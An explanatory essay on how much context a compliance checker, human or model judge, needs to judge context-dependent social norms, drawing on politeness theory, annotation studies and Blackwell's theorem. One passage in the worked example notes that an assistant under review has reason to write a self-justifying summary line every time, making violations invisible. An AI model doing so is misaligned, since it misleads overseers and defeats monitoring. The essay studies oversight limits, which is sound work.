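# Context-dependent social norms and the information a compliance checker needs

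## Social norms, checkers and the claim that checking is easier than doing

Social norms are a group's informal rules about how its members should behave, in serious matters such as keeping promises and small ones such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. They need not be written down, and people enforce them mostly through disapproval, gossip and exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about which conduct is proper, permitted, compulsory or off limits "for various members in different situations". Anyone who applies a norm therefore needs to know who is acting and in what situation.

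The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes two attempts by philosophers to define norms more exactly. In Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm when they believe that enough others in the relevant group follow it in a given type of situation, and that enough others expect them to do the same. In the account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, a principle is a norm within a group if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that they do. Both definitions leave details open, such as the type of situation or the group, and someone has to specify them before anyone can use the norm to judge a case.

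A law, unlike a norm, has an official text and officials who enforce it, though the two often overlap, as with the side of the road people drive on. In *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and separately rate the actions' legality, the social pressure around them and their goodness or badness. Raters saw strong social pressure around some actions that they found morally neutral, and they left some morally charged actions to the individual's discretion.

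Norms are harder to distinguish from moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a test proposed by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, based on whether an act would still be wrong in another place or time and whether it would still be wrong if the authority in charge allowed it. By their fourth birthday, most children treat hitting another child as wrong in both cases, but treat breaches such as calling the teacher by her first name as wrong only where a rule forbids them. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral matters, so the distinction may vary by culture. Under Turiel's test, manners are mostly conventions. Privacy seems to be partly conventional and partly moral, since passing on a friend's diagnosis breaks an expectation about who tells whom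 and may also do harm.

### One remark, three kinds of context

Context means the facts outside an action that the verdict depends on. For the remark "you need to get out more", the verdict depends on at least three kinds of context.

A compliance checker needs to know the relationship between the speaker and the listener. Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, asked annotators whether messages would offend the listener or make them uncomfortable if they came from someone in a particular relationship with the listener. The annotators accepted the message in the paper's title from a friend, a sibling, a domestic partner or a parent, but rejected it from a complete stranger.

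Whether the remark is acceptable also depends on the facts of the situation, even when the relationship stays the same. Nobody minds if a close friend says it to someone who has just complained about a third weekend of television. It would be cruel for the same friend to say it to someone who has spent two months at home nursing a dying parent.

The third kind is convention, which is what a given group expects and accepts in a given kind of situation. Friends who tease each other often will take the remark as affectionate, but it is intrusive in an office where people keep their private lives to themselves. Forbes and colleagues give the example of greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, which can be ordinary or unacceptable depending on the culture of the people involved. Some conventions, called role norms, apply to people in a particular position, such as doctor, teacher or service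 agent. For example, a doctor might have a duty to tell a housebound patient something that a stranger should keep quiet about.

The three kinds interact. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *NORMBANK* that drinking soda is typically fine while working, and typically fine for a waiter, but not for a waiter who is working. They call such norms non-monotonic, a term from logic meaning that an added fact can cancel a conclusion that was sound without it. A flip is a change in a checker's verdict on the same action caused by seeing different context.

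### What a checker may see

A checker is any person or program that judges whether an action complied with a norm, and the actor is the person or AI system that took the action. A personnel officer reading a complaint is a checker, and so is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's conversations. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a procedure in which one AI agent tries to provoke bad behavior from the model under test and a separate model judges the transcript. Leike calls this procedure very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment.

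Checkers differ a great deal in what they have in front of them. From least to most, a checker may see:

1. The action alone, here the words "you need to get out more".
2. The action and a general rule, such as "don't comment on how strangers live".
3. The action and a summary, a shortened account of what happened: "a man told a coworker that she needed to get out more".
4. The full record, meaning everything that anyone recorded about the action and its circumstances, such as the whole message thread and the office's code of conduct.
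5. The full record and the chance to ask questions of the people involved.

A checker that judges without the relevant context is context-blind, and one that has it is context-aware. Moving down the list makes a checker more likely to be context-aware but doesn't guarantee it. Two coworkers who grew up on the same street may never mention it in writing, in which case even the full record lacks the most important context. A summary can leave out more, depending on what its writer thought worth keeping.

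A checker that is given only an action tends to assume the most ordinary context for it. Ziems and colleagues tested Delphi, an AI system that other researchers had trained to give moral verdicts on short descriptions. It rated both yelling and asking someone personal questions about their sex life as inappropriate. Those are reasonable guesses, but they are wrong when the person yelling is on a roller coaster or the person asking is a doctor at a routine checkup. By contrast, Forbes and colleagues observe that people who read only "punching someone" ask why it happened and whether it was justified. The longer description "punching a friend who stole from me" also involves rules about theft, betrayal and revenge.

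Three measures describe how well a checker does. Recall is the share of real violations that the checker flags, so a checker that catches 30 violations out of 40 has a recall of 75%. A false alarm is a compliant action that the checker flags as a violation. Agreement between raters is how often people who independently judge the same cases reach the same verdicts, usually corrected for agreement by chance.

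The last of these matters because the raters' verdicts usually serve as the right answers. In a study by Jurgens and colleagues, two annotators' agreement on appropriateness was initially 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then went through their disagreements, many of which were about what a message meant, and revised their ratings once they had settled on a reading. Agreement rose to 0.92. Some of that rise may come from the annotators persuading each other, but it suggests that raters who share an understanding of what happened often share a verdict too.

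### The argument that checking is easier

Many researchers hold that judging a piece of work takes less skill and effort than producing it. If this is true of norms, a checker could supervise an actor much more capable than itself. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives the fullest statement of this view, calling "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle. Leike's examples include sports fans, who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers, who can compare smartphones they could never build. Assessing an employee's work also takes an employer far less time than the work takes the employee, and Leike argues that promotions and firings would be close to random if such assessments did not work at all.

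Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. At a conference that rejects three in four papers, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees that spend 12 hours on a paper therefore agree more often than chance, but by less than the 77% figure alone suggests.

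The usual explanation is that a producer has to search a huge number of possibilities for an answer, while a checker has only one candidate to examine. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that any checker can serve as a producer by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the difference between the two jobs is the work of searching. There is also experimental support. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open language models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it.

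The standard analogy comes from mathematics. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Computer scientists study the general question as P versus NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check that quickly. If P equaled NP, then "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable" (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, 2026). Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but the question was still open in early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic counterpart the month before, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing warm-up for the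 main problem.

### Published doubts

Leike names exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than doing. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours, and work designed to deceive the checker may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Wei adds that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, while testing it would take years.

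The mathematical analogy also has a selection problem. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot be used to show that checking is easy in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than doing. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the claim that checking is easier than doing. On Wentworth's reading, Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, so people can delegate work to others, or to AI, and trust themselves to recognize a good result. Wentworth doubts this, citing the ordinary goods in his own house, because buyers routinely pay for things with faults they never notice.

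Defenders of the claim that checking is easier than doing reasonably reply that a customer who cannot tell whether a product is good enough can ask for one that is clearly good, and that a fault is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. The first point helps a manager who approves messages before they go out. It does little for a reviewer who has to rule on something a man has already said to a coworker.

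### What the analogy takes for granted

In the mathematical cases the checker holds the whole problem. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* tells how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in 2003, and remarks that anyone with the same data could check the itinerary. The same condition appears in formal work. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that learning to verify does not require learning to generate. Its definition of a task has two parts: a set of prompts, and a function C that assigns to each prompt x a set of correct responses C(x). A verifier r has to score every correct response y⁺ above every incorrect one y⁻ by some margin δ:

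r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ

The verifier receives x along with the response, and C(x) is fixed in advance. With social norms, both conditions are in doubt.

Whether a remark is acceptable depends on the situation, the relationship and the convention, which the actor often knows far better than the checker does. Suppose a checker sees only the words "you need to get out more", once from a sister and once from a stranger. If the remark is acceptable only from the sister, a checker that treats identical inputs alike will get one of the two cases wrong. Greater intelligence would not help, because the checker lacks the information that distinguishes them. Similarly, someone given a completed Sudoku without the printed clues can confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, but not that the grid solves the puzzle in the newspaper. The sister knows the context and hardly needs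 to search for an acceptable remark. Leike's essay describes a similar problem among shoppers, who judge phones well but nutritional supplements badly because they have no laboratory to test what is in the pill.

The other difficulty is C(x), the standard itself. One of Wei's conditions for easy verification is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Wei also notes that an answer key makes checking much easier, but norms rarely come with one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) separates judging a candidate against a specification from writing the specification, which it treats as a form of generation. A checker that has to work out what a particular office accepts is doing some of the harder job of writing the specification.

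Social norms also change over time. Smoking in public without asking, for example, was once unremarkable. When Davidson and colleagues replaced one invented fact with another in the training data, the models began to produce the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. Nobody ran that experiment on social norms, but if norms behave like facts in this respect, a model judge could approve conduct under an old norm that it no longer follows itself.

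Even a checker with a good deal of context may still be missing a relevant fact. Researchers could confirm the length of Helsgaun's tour with simple arithmetic, but confirming that no shorter tour existed took fourteen more months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer, because they had to rule out every alternative. "This remark was fine" is more like the claim that no shorter tour exists, since one further fact could overturn it. The checker needs some reason to think that no such fact exists, and often only the people who were there could supply that reason.

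Checking may still be easier than doing when the actor and checker have the same information. An experimenter can test how much this condition matters by keeping the action fixed, varying what the checker sees, and counting how often the checker's verdict changes.

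## What a summary can lose, with a worked example

A checker who reads a summary instead of the full record saves time but loses information. Whether the loss matters depends on the verdict the checker has to reach. Statisticians worked out the general rule in the early 1950s.

### Why a summary cannot beat the full record

A summary is derived from the full record, so anyone who has the record can produce the same summary and apply any rule that a reader of the summary could use. Suppose a supervisor sees a one-line summary of each customer call and approves every call whose summary includes the word "apologized". A colleague with the recordings can apply the same rule, but can also make an exception when the apology was sarcastic. The best checker with the record therefore does at least as well as the best checker with the summary.

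Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved a general version of this, in which an experiment is any source of evidence. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if a decision maker with A can achieve any level of risk that is achievable with B, whatever the possible actions and the losses attached to them. Blackwell showed that this is true whenever someone who has only A's results could imitate B's, if necessary by rolling dice. Economists then call B a garbling of A. For a record r, a summary s and a correct verdict v, the condition is

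P(s | v) = Σᵣ K(s | r) P(r | v)

where P stands for probability and K(s | r) is the chance that the writer turns record r into summary s. The writer may be careless or even random, but must work from the record alone. If the writer also overheard the call, the summary may contain something that the record lacks, and the result no longer applies.

Conversely, if A is at least as good as B for every decision, then B must be a garbling of A. In 1951 Blackwell proved this only for questions with two possible answers. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. A compliance verdict has two possible answers, so the comparison depends only on false alarms and missed violations. A checker with the records can match the recall of any checker that uses summaries, without raising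 more false alarms.

The phrase "for every decision" matters because losing information may hurt one decision and not another. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a signal that is right three times in four. Seeing one such signal is equivalent to seeing two independent ones and forgetting one of them. Suppose the signals are witnesses who report whether an assistant broke a rule, and that half of all cases are violations. A checker who hears one witness is right 75% of the time. Hearing a second doesn't help, because the two witnesses either agree or leave the checker to toss a coin. Now suppose that only one case in five is a violation. A single witness who reports a violation is more likely to be wrong than right, so a checker who hears only one does best by approving everything, which is right 80% of the time. Two witnesses who both report a violation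 are probably right, so hearing both raises accuracy to 86.25%.

The theorem concerns what a checker could achieve, which a given checker may not match. As stated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), it applies to Bayesian decision makers, who weigh all their evidence correctly. A tired reviewer may well do better with one good page than with four hundred. The full record also has limits. Liu (2026) notes in *Blackwell Boundaries* that an organization can degrade a rich monitoring log into a poor one but may be unable to do the reverse, and even a rich log records only part of what happened.

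### When a summary loses nothing

A compliance checker has only one decision to make about each action. For that purpose a summary loses nothing exactly when all records that share the summary deserve the same verdict. If f(r) is the summary of record r and v(r) is the verdict it deserves, there has to be some rule h such that

v(r) = h(f(r)) for every record r

If no such rule exists, some cases that deserve different verdicts will look identical to the checker, as the sister's remark and the stranger's did.

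When records are grouped by summary, the most accurate checker gives each group the verdict that most of its members deserve. The size of the loss depends on how many records deserve a different verdict from the one their group receives.

A final diagnosis, for example, is a very short summary of a patient's care. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital admissions to AI systems in stages, giving each system only the evidence available at that point, and had clinical raters assess every decision. In the 96 cardiology admissions from one hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. Knowing that the diagnosis was right may be enough to judge how well a system diagnoses. But a safety checker can't use it to identify the safe runs, because safe and unsafe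 runs reached acceptable diagnoses in roughly equal numbers.

### A forwarded address

Suppose an assistant, human or AI, forwards a customer's address to an outside firm 1,000 times. This is proper only when the customer asked for it. The customer asked in 900 cases and did not in the other 100.

All 1,000 cases look identical to a checker who sees only the action. The checker's most accurate policy is to approve them all, which gives 90% accuracy and catches no violations.

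Now the checker also receives a summary of each case. The summary includes "forwarded to complete the order" in all 900 proper cases and in 60 of the improper ones. That statement may be true even in those 60, for example if the assistant used a courier the customer had never agreed to. The checker approves these 960 cases and flags the other 40, all of which are violations. Recall rises from zero to 40%, but 60 of the 960 approved cases, or 6.25%, are still violations.

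If the assistant writes the sentence every time, the summary no longer distinguishes one case from another, and recall returns to zero. An assistant whose work is under review has an obvious reason to do this, as do people giving their side of a dispute. A checker who notices this can stop trusting the sentence, but then has only the action to judge by.

| What the checker sees | Cases approved | Accuracy | Recall | Violations among approved cases |
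|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 1,000 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| The action and the summary | 960 | 94% | 40% | 6.25% |
| The action and a summary that never varies | 1,000 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Whether the customer asked | 900 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The accuracy column makes the context-blind checker look better than it is. It scores 90% only because 90% of the cases are proper, and if 99% were proper, it would score 99% while still catching no violations. The proportion of violations also affects the summary reader's results. If half of the 1,000 cases were improper and the sentence still appeared in 60% of the improper ones, the checker would approve 800 cases, and 300 of them (37.5%) would be violations, though recall would still be 40%.

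Recall can mislead too. A checker who sees only the action and flags 30% of cases at random will catch about 30 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag about 270 proper cases. Its recall is 30%, though it has no ability to tell violations from proper cases. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) corrects for this by pairing each faulty run of a customer-service agent with the clean run it came from, and subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean runs from its flag rate on the faulty ones. The expected difference is zero when a fault leaves no trace in what the judge reads, yet one judge's recall on such faults was 34% to 76%.

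The best policy also depends on how bad each error is. The group of 960 has 15 proper cases for every violation, so a checker who thinks a missed violation is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm should flag the whole group. Without the summary, the checker should flag all 1,000 cases if the ratio is above nine. A checker who puts the ratio at 12 would therefore flag 40 cases with the summary and all 1,000 without it.

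### The fact that decides the case

In this example, every case depends only on whether the customer asked. A checker who knows that doesn't need the rest of the correspondence, the order history or the assistant's explanation. A one-word summary that records this fact is enough, and may serve the checker better than ten pages that omit it.

The deciding fact varies from case to case. If the outside firm is investigating fraud on the customer's account, the assistant may have to send the address whether or not the customer asked. If the customer is a child, a parent's request may matter more. Sometimes the deciding fact is a motive. A doctor may send a patient's X-ray to a private clinic for treatment or for profit, and Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) point out in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that an auditor who observes only behavior can never be sure of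 the motive. A form with a box for "customer asked" would work for most of the thousand cases but fail for these.

The writer of the summary therefore has to know in advance what the verdict will depend on. Blackwell also showed that a summary can be reduced, without losing anything, to how likely the evidence is under each possible answer relative to the others. With two possible answers, this is a single number that measures how strongly the record points to a violation. But to calculate it, the writer has to weigh the whole record, which is most of the work of judging the case. So a short summary can be adequate, but often only because its writer has already done the checking.

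In cases like this, complying is easier than checking. The assistant usually has the deciding fact, because the request was in the message it was answering. It only has to read the message and forward the address if the customer asked. The checker may have to search months of correspondence for the request, which may have been made in a phone call that nobody recorded.

### What the checker may know that the actor did not

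The checker can also have advantages over the assistant. The assistant may have had seconds to decide, while the checker can take an afternoon, consult a lawyer and compare all 1,000 cases with each other. The checker can also phone customers. If 60 of the 960 approved cases are violations, phoning the customers in 50 approved cases chosen at random would uncover about three. Most of the violations would remain undetected, but the checker would learn how far to trust the sentence in the summary. Some evidence also becomes available only later, such as a complaint that arrives a month after the assistant forwarded the address.

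Later evidence can distort a verdict as well as improve it. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by the information available at the time. Hindsight bias, a related error, makes an outcome seem more predictable once it is known. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a study in which language models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people do.

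Nakayashiki's own experiment shows how a summary can pass on this kind of error. A language model read about an agent that had sensibly chosen the more reliable of two tools, but the tool had failed by chance. The model then wrote a short lesson for next time. A fresh session of the same model chose between the tools with access to the complete log of their past performance. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. The log already contained all the evidence in the lesson, so an ideal reader would have ignored the lesson.

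Some of these choices were defensible, because when the log did not state that failures were independent, a recent failure could indicate a continuing fault. The effect was about four times as large in those cases. The models were also choosing tools, not judging anyone's conduct. Even so, a checker given both a record and a summary of it may do worse than one given only the record. When Nakayashiki told the lesson writers to consider only what was known before the outcome, the rate fell to 7.5%, still far above 0.4%.

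Chen and colleagues faced the same problem in their medical study. They gave their model judge each patient's final diagnosis, because it reveals risks that were easy to miss during treatment, but withheld all other evidence from after the decision. They told the judge to assess each decision on the evidence available at the time, accept any medically defensible alternative, and not penalize a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. The judge could rate potential harm as moderate or severe only if there was a credible consequence for that patient.

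The model judge still rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinical raters. Hindsight doesn't obviously explain the gap, since the raters also knew the final diagnosis. In a pilot, ten of the raters assessed the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16, little better than chance. People with the same information can still reach different verdicts if they use different thresholds.

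### True facts and the facts available at the time

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to forward an address, then withdraws the request by emailing another department, whose email the assistant cannot see. If the assistant forwards the address, the true facts make this a violation, because the customer no longer wanted it, but the assistant complied given what it could have known. The reverse can happen when an assistant forwards an address without checking for a request and the customer happens to have made one by phone.

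Philosophers similarly distinguish what a person ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given the evidence. The two can conflict even when the person knows exactly which fact they are missing. In a well-known puzzle, 100 miners are all in one of two shafts as floodwater rises, and the rescuer cannot tell which. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all of them, blocking the other drowns all of them, and blocking neither drowns ten. Most people think the rescuer should block neither. Yet a checker who goes by the true facts will always fault that choice, since blocking the miners' shaft would have saved everyone.

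Under American law, courts judge a police officer's use of force by what the officer knew, but they can consider everything that led up to it. In 2016 a police officer near Houston, Roberto Felix, stopped a driver named Ashtian Barnes over suspected toll violations. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and two seconds later fired into the car, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and found the shooting lawful. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that limit because earlier events may show why a reasonable officer would have seen ambiguous conduct as threatening or harmless. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the shooting was justified.

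The case is a clear example of a flip because one appeals judge, Higginbotham, reached both answers. Higginbotham wrote the opinion that upheld the shooting under the two-second rule, and a separate one explaining that the shooting was unreasonable on a wider view. Even the wider view is limited to the facts "as then known to the officer". If police find a gun in a car afterwards, it cannot justify a shot by an officer who had no reason to suspect one.

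The right standard depends on what the verdict is for. The true facts matter most to someone deciding whether to apologize to the customer or retrieve the address. Someone deciding whether to discipline or retrain the assistant has more reason to ask what it could have known. "Could have known" is a better test than "knew" because otherwise an assistant could escape blame by not reading its messages.

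The number of violations depends on whether the assistant is judged by the true facts or by the facts available to it. Suppose that in 30 of the 100 improper cases, an order form wrongly showed that the customer had asked, and the assistant had no reason to doubt it. Then there are 100 violations by the true facts and 70 by the facts available. A checker who phones every customer and flags all 100 cases is right by the true facts, but has raised 30 false alarms if the question is whether the assistant acted properly.

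The standard for judging the assistant also changes what a summary has to include. If the checker goes by the true facts, "The customer had not asked" is enough to decide all 1,000 cases. To judge the assistant by what it could have known, the checker also needs the order form and, where a customer withdrew a request, when the assistant could first have seen the withdrawal.

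## The same message sent to a friend, a boss or a stranger

Whether a remark is polite often depends on the relationship between the two people. The social psychologist Howard Giles gives the example of an English schoolboy who asks a friend for the time with "Wassa time, then?" and a teacher with "Excuse me, sir, may I have the correct time please?" If the boy swapped the two phrasings, the teacher would probably find him rude, and the friend would suspect a joke.

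### Face and the weight of a request

The best-known account of such differences is *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987), a study of how speakers of different languages phrase polite remarks. It starts from face, a person's public self-image, which consists of the wish to be approved of (positive face) and the wish to be left free to act (negative face). Some acts threaten face by their nature. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face because it presses them to do something.

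A speaker who wants to borrow ten pounds can ask outright ("Lend me ten pounds"), which Brown and Levinson call going bald on record. Positive politeness adds warmth or fellow feeling ("You're a pal, lend me ten pounds"). Negative politeness plays down the imposition ("I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly lend me ten pounds?"). An off-record speaker only hints ("I've left my wallet at home"), and a very cautious one says nothing. The more threatening the act, the further along this list the speaker should go. Brown and Levinson express the threat as a weight:

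W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition in the culture concerned.

Suppose each term runs from 1 to 7. Asking the time is a tiny imposition, so R is 1 whoever the boy asks. With the friend, D and P are also 1, so the weight is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With the teacher, D might be 3 and P might be 4, so the weight is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. If people accept bald requests up to a weight of 4, "Wassa time, then?" is fine for the friend and too blunt for the teacher. The numbers are invented, but the difference in outcome doesn't depend on their exact values.

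Brown and Levinson wrote about how speakers choose their words. A checker starts from the words and has to judge whether they were polite enough for the weight of the request. The message usually gives a fair idea of R, how much is being asked, since anyone can see that asking the time is a small request. It often reveals little about D, the social distance between speaker and hearer, or P, the hearer's power over the speaker, both of which the speaker knows without thinking.

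The weight also loses information. If the boy asks his friend for a large loan, R might be 6, and the weight is 1 + 1 + 6 = 8, the same as for asking the teacher the time. Yet "Excuse me, sir" would be a strange way to begin a request to a friend. A checker given only the total could tell that the boy should take some care, but not whether he owed warmth or deference. Grainger, in *We're Not In A Club Now*, objects more broadly that the formula reduces context to a few background variables from which a speaker computes a strategy, and so leaves context little part in what a remark means.

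### Whether the theory fits all cultures

The main objection to the theory is that its notion of face is Western. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, used evidence from Japanese to argue that people in Japan care less about protecting a personal territory than about their position in a group and the group's acceptance of them. If so, negative face is a poor description of what Japanese politeness protects. Japanese speakers also use honorifics, forms that mark respect, even when they are not asking for anything or criticizing anyone. On this view, they are following a rule about rank rather than softening a threat to face.

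Brown and Levinson had already answered part of this criticism by claiming only that the "bare bones" of face were universal and expecting each society to elaborate on them, as Haugh and Kádár (2013) explain in *Understandings of Politeness*. Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining politeness, face and the Japanese language*, went further, arguing that the principles behind Japanese honorifics are not basically different from those behind polite English, and that speakers use both strategically. Critics still doubt that even this minimal idea of face can accommodate cultures that do not start from the independent individual.

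A compliance checker doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even if Brown and Levinson are right, it needs local values for distance, power and imposition, which can be hard to judge. Persian speakers, for example, practice taarof, an etiquette in which a polite person may refuse an offer they mean to accept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a test in which leading models fell more than 40% short of native speakers where taarof was expected, because they defaulted to Western directness.

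People who share a culture can still disagree about whether a remark is insulting. Haugh and Kádár discuss a scene from the film *The Social Network* between two American college students in the same part of the country. Mark, who attends Harvard, tells his girlfriend Erica that if a club admits him, he will take her to events where she will meet people she wouldn't normally meet. Erica takes this to mean that she ranks below them, and breaks up with him. Mark insists that he was stating a fact. Haugh and Kádár add that much of Erica's offense shows in her face and tone of voice, which a transcript would omit.

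### What wording alone reveals

Wording carries a good deal of information about politeness. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected nearly 11,000 requests that users of Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange made to each other. Five raters scored each request on a slider from very impolite to very polite. The collection became known as the Stanford politeness corpus.

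The raters were told to imagine that every request came from a coworker by email. This held what Brown and Levinson call distance roughly constant, so most of the variation came from the words. On a scale where the average request scored 0 and the standard deviation was 0.7, Wikipedia requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87. Those with "could" or "would" averaged 0.47, compared with 0.09 for "can" or "will". Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence averaged 0.49, but those that opened with it averaged −0.30, perhaps because a sentence like "Please do not remove warnings" is still an order.

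A simple program that used such cues could distinguish the most polite quarter of Wikipedia requests from the least polite quarter 83.8% of the time, nearly matching a fresh group of human raters (86.7%). The test left out the middle half of the requests, on which the original raters were divided, so it shows only that wording can distinguish the clearer cases. All five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite, but for only 8% and 3% of the two quarters between. Five random guesses would all match about 6% of the time. Some of this disagreement is built in, since a request on which raters disagree tends to get a middling average.

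Polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to win election to senior positions, but the program's politeness scores for them fell once they were elected. Brown and Levinson's theory predicts this, because other editors then have less power over the speaker, which lowers P. A checker with only the text would record worse manners, although the new administrator may owe less deference.

Researchers still build checkers of this kind. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) includes a prompt for a model judge that scores requests from −2 to +2 on cues much like those in the Stanford corpus, including the position of "please". The judge rates how a request would sound to "a typical recipient", without being told the relationship between sender and recipient. This is a reasonable measure of polite wording but a poor measure of compliance. *Formal Adequacy Index* (2026), which concerns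 Polish, similarly distinguishes formality, a feature of the text, from appropriateness, the match between the text and what people expect in the situation.

### Forty-nine relationships

Jurgens and colleagues, whose example "you need to get out more" appeared earlier, collected direct judgments of appropriateness. They listed 49 relationships, from parent and best friend to landlord, rival and a person one is having an affair with. For each message and relationship, an annotator first decided whether anyone in that relationship would plausibly say it. A doctor, for instance, would not ask a patient to cook a hamburger. The annotator rated the message's appropriateness only if it was plausible.

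The annotators made 12,236 judgments on 5,299 messages. They found "I'm glad we're friends" appropriate from a sibling or a childhood friend but inappropriate from a stranger or an acquaintance, though nothing in the wording is impolite. It also mattered which person in the relationship was speaking. Jurgens and colleagues point out that a teacher can ask a student "Do you need help writing that?", while the same question from a student to a teacher may seem rude.

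The researchers selected these messages deliberately, because randomly chosen comments had rarely produced interesting cases in pilot tests. Four annotators first wrote 401 messages that they expected to be fine in some relationships and not in others. They took inspiration from conversational comments that the discussion site Reddit had marked as controversial. The researchers then trained a classifier to find more messages whose verdict seemed likely to depend on the relationship, and annotators skipped any that looked offensive from anyone or otherwise seemed not to depend on context.

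This was a sensible way to study how relationships matter, but it can't show how often they matter. Annotators judged 38% of the cases inappropriate, but that figure doesn't estimate how often people offend each other. The data also don't show how many mistakes a checker without context would make on ordinary messages. It might make very few, since context rarely changes the verdict in random samples of online comments.

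Jurgens and colleagues separately tried to estimate how often a message's appropriateness depends on the relationship. They ran their best model on 47,801 lines of film dialogue to predict whether each line would still be appropriate if the characters had a different relationship. Of the lines the model classified as appropriate as spoken, it classified about 19% as inappropriate in another relationship. No person checked these classifications line by line, the model tended to flag too much, and screenwriters have reasons to avoid bland conversation. The 19% is therefore a rough indication that the problem extends beyond hand-picked messages.

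### What the agreement figures imply

On a set of 71 messages, agreement between two annotators rose from 0.46 to 0.92 once they had settled what each message meant, so much of their original disagreement was about meaning rather than norms. For instance, "At least you called him by his correct name" could be encouragement after a mistake or a dig at someone who should have known more. Two people who agree about when insults are acceptable can still disagree about this remark if only one of them thinks it is an insult.

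A checker needs context to work out what the speaker meant and to decide whether that was acceptable. The relationship between the speaker and the recipient helps with both. "You are so dumb" is probably a joke between best friends, and best friends also tolerate more rudeness from each other.

The evidence is limited because the two annotators may have persuaded each other. A stronger test would give new annotators the agreed meaning and see whether they reached the same verdicts. The project also had only five annotators, all of them study authors. After the two annotators settled what the messages meant, their agreement on whether a message was plausible rose only from 0.56 to 0.72. They still had somewhat different ideas of what people in a given relationship say to each other, which is partly a question of convention.

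### Checkers with and without the relationship

Jurgens and colleagues then compared several programs on messages that the programs had not seen before. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that really are inappropriate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Checker | Told the relationship? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
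| Random guesses | No | 0.436 | 0.368 | 0.399 |
| Perspective API | No | 0.422 | 0.097 | 0.157 |
| Best trained model (Flan-T5-XL) | Yes | 0.666 | 0.736 | 0.698 |

Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a comment is, gave each message the same label for every relationship. It caught about 10 out of 100 inappropriate cases and raised 13 false alarms. The best model caught about 74 and raised 37. Perspective did worse than random guessing because it flagged so few cases.

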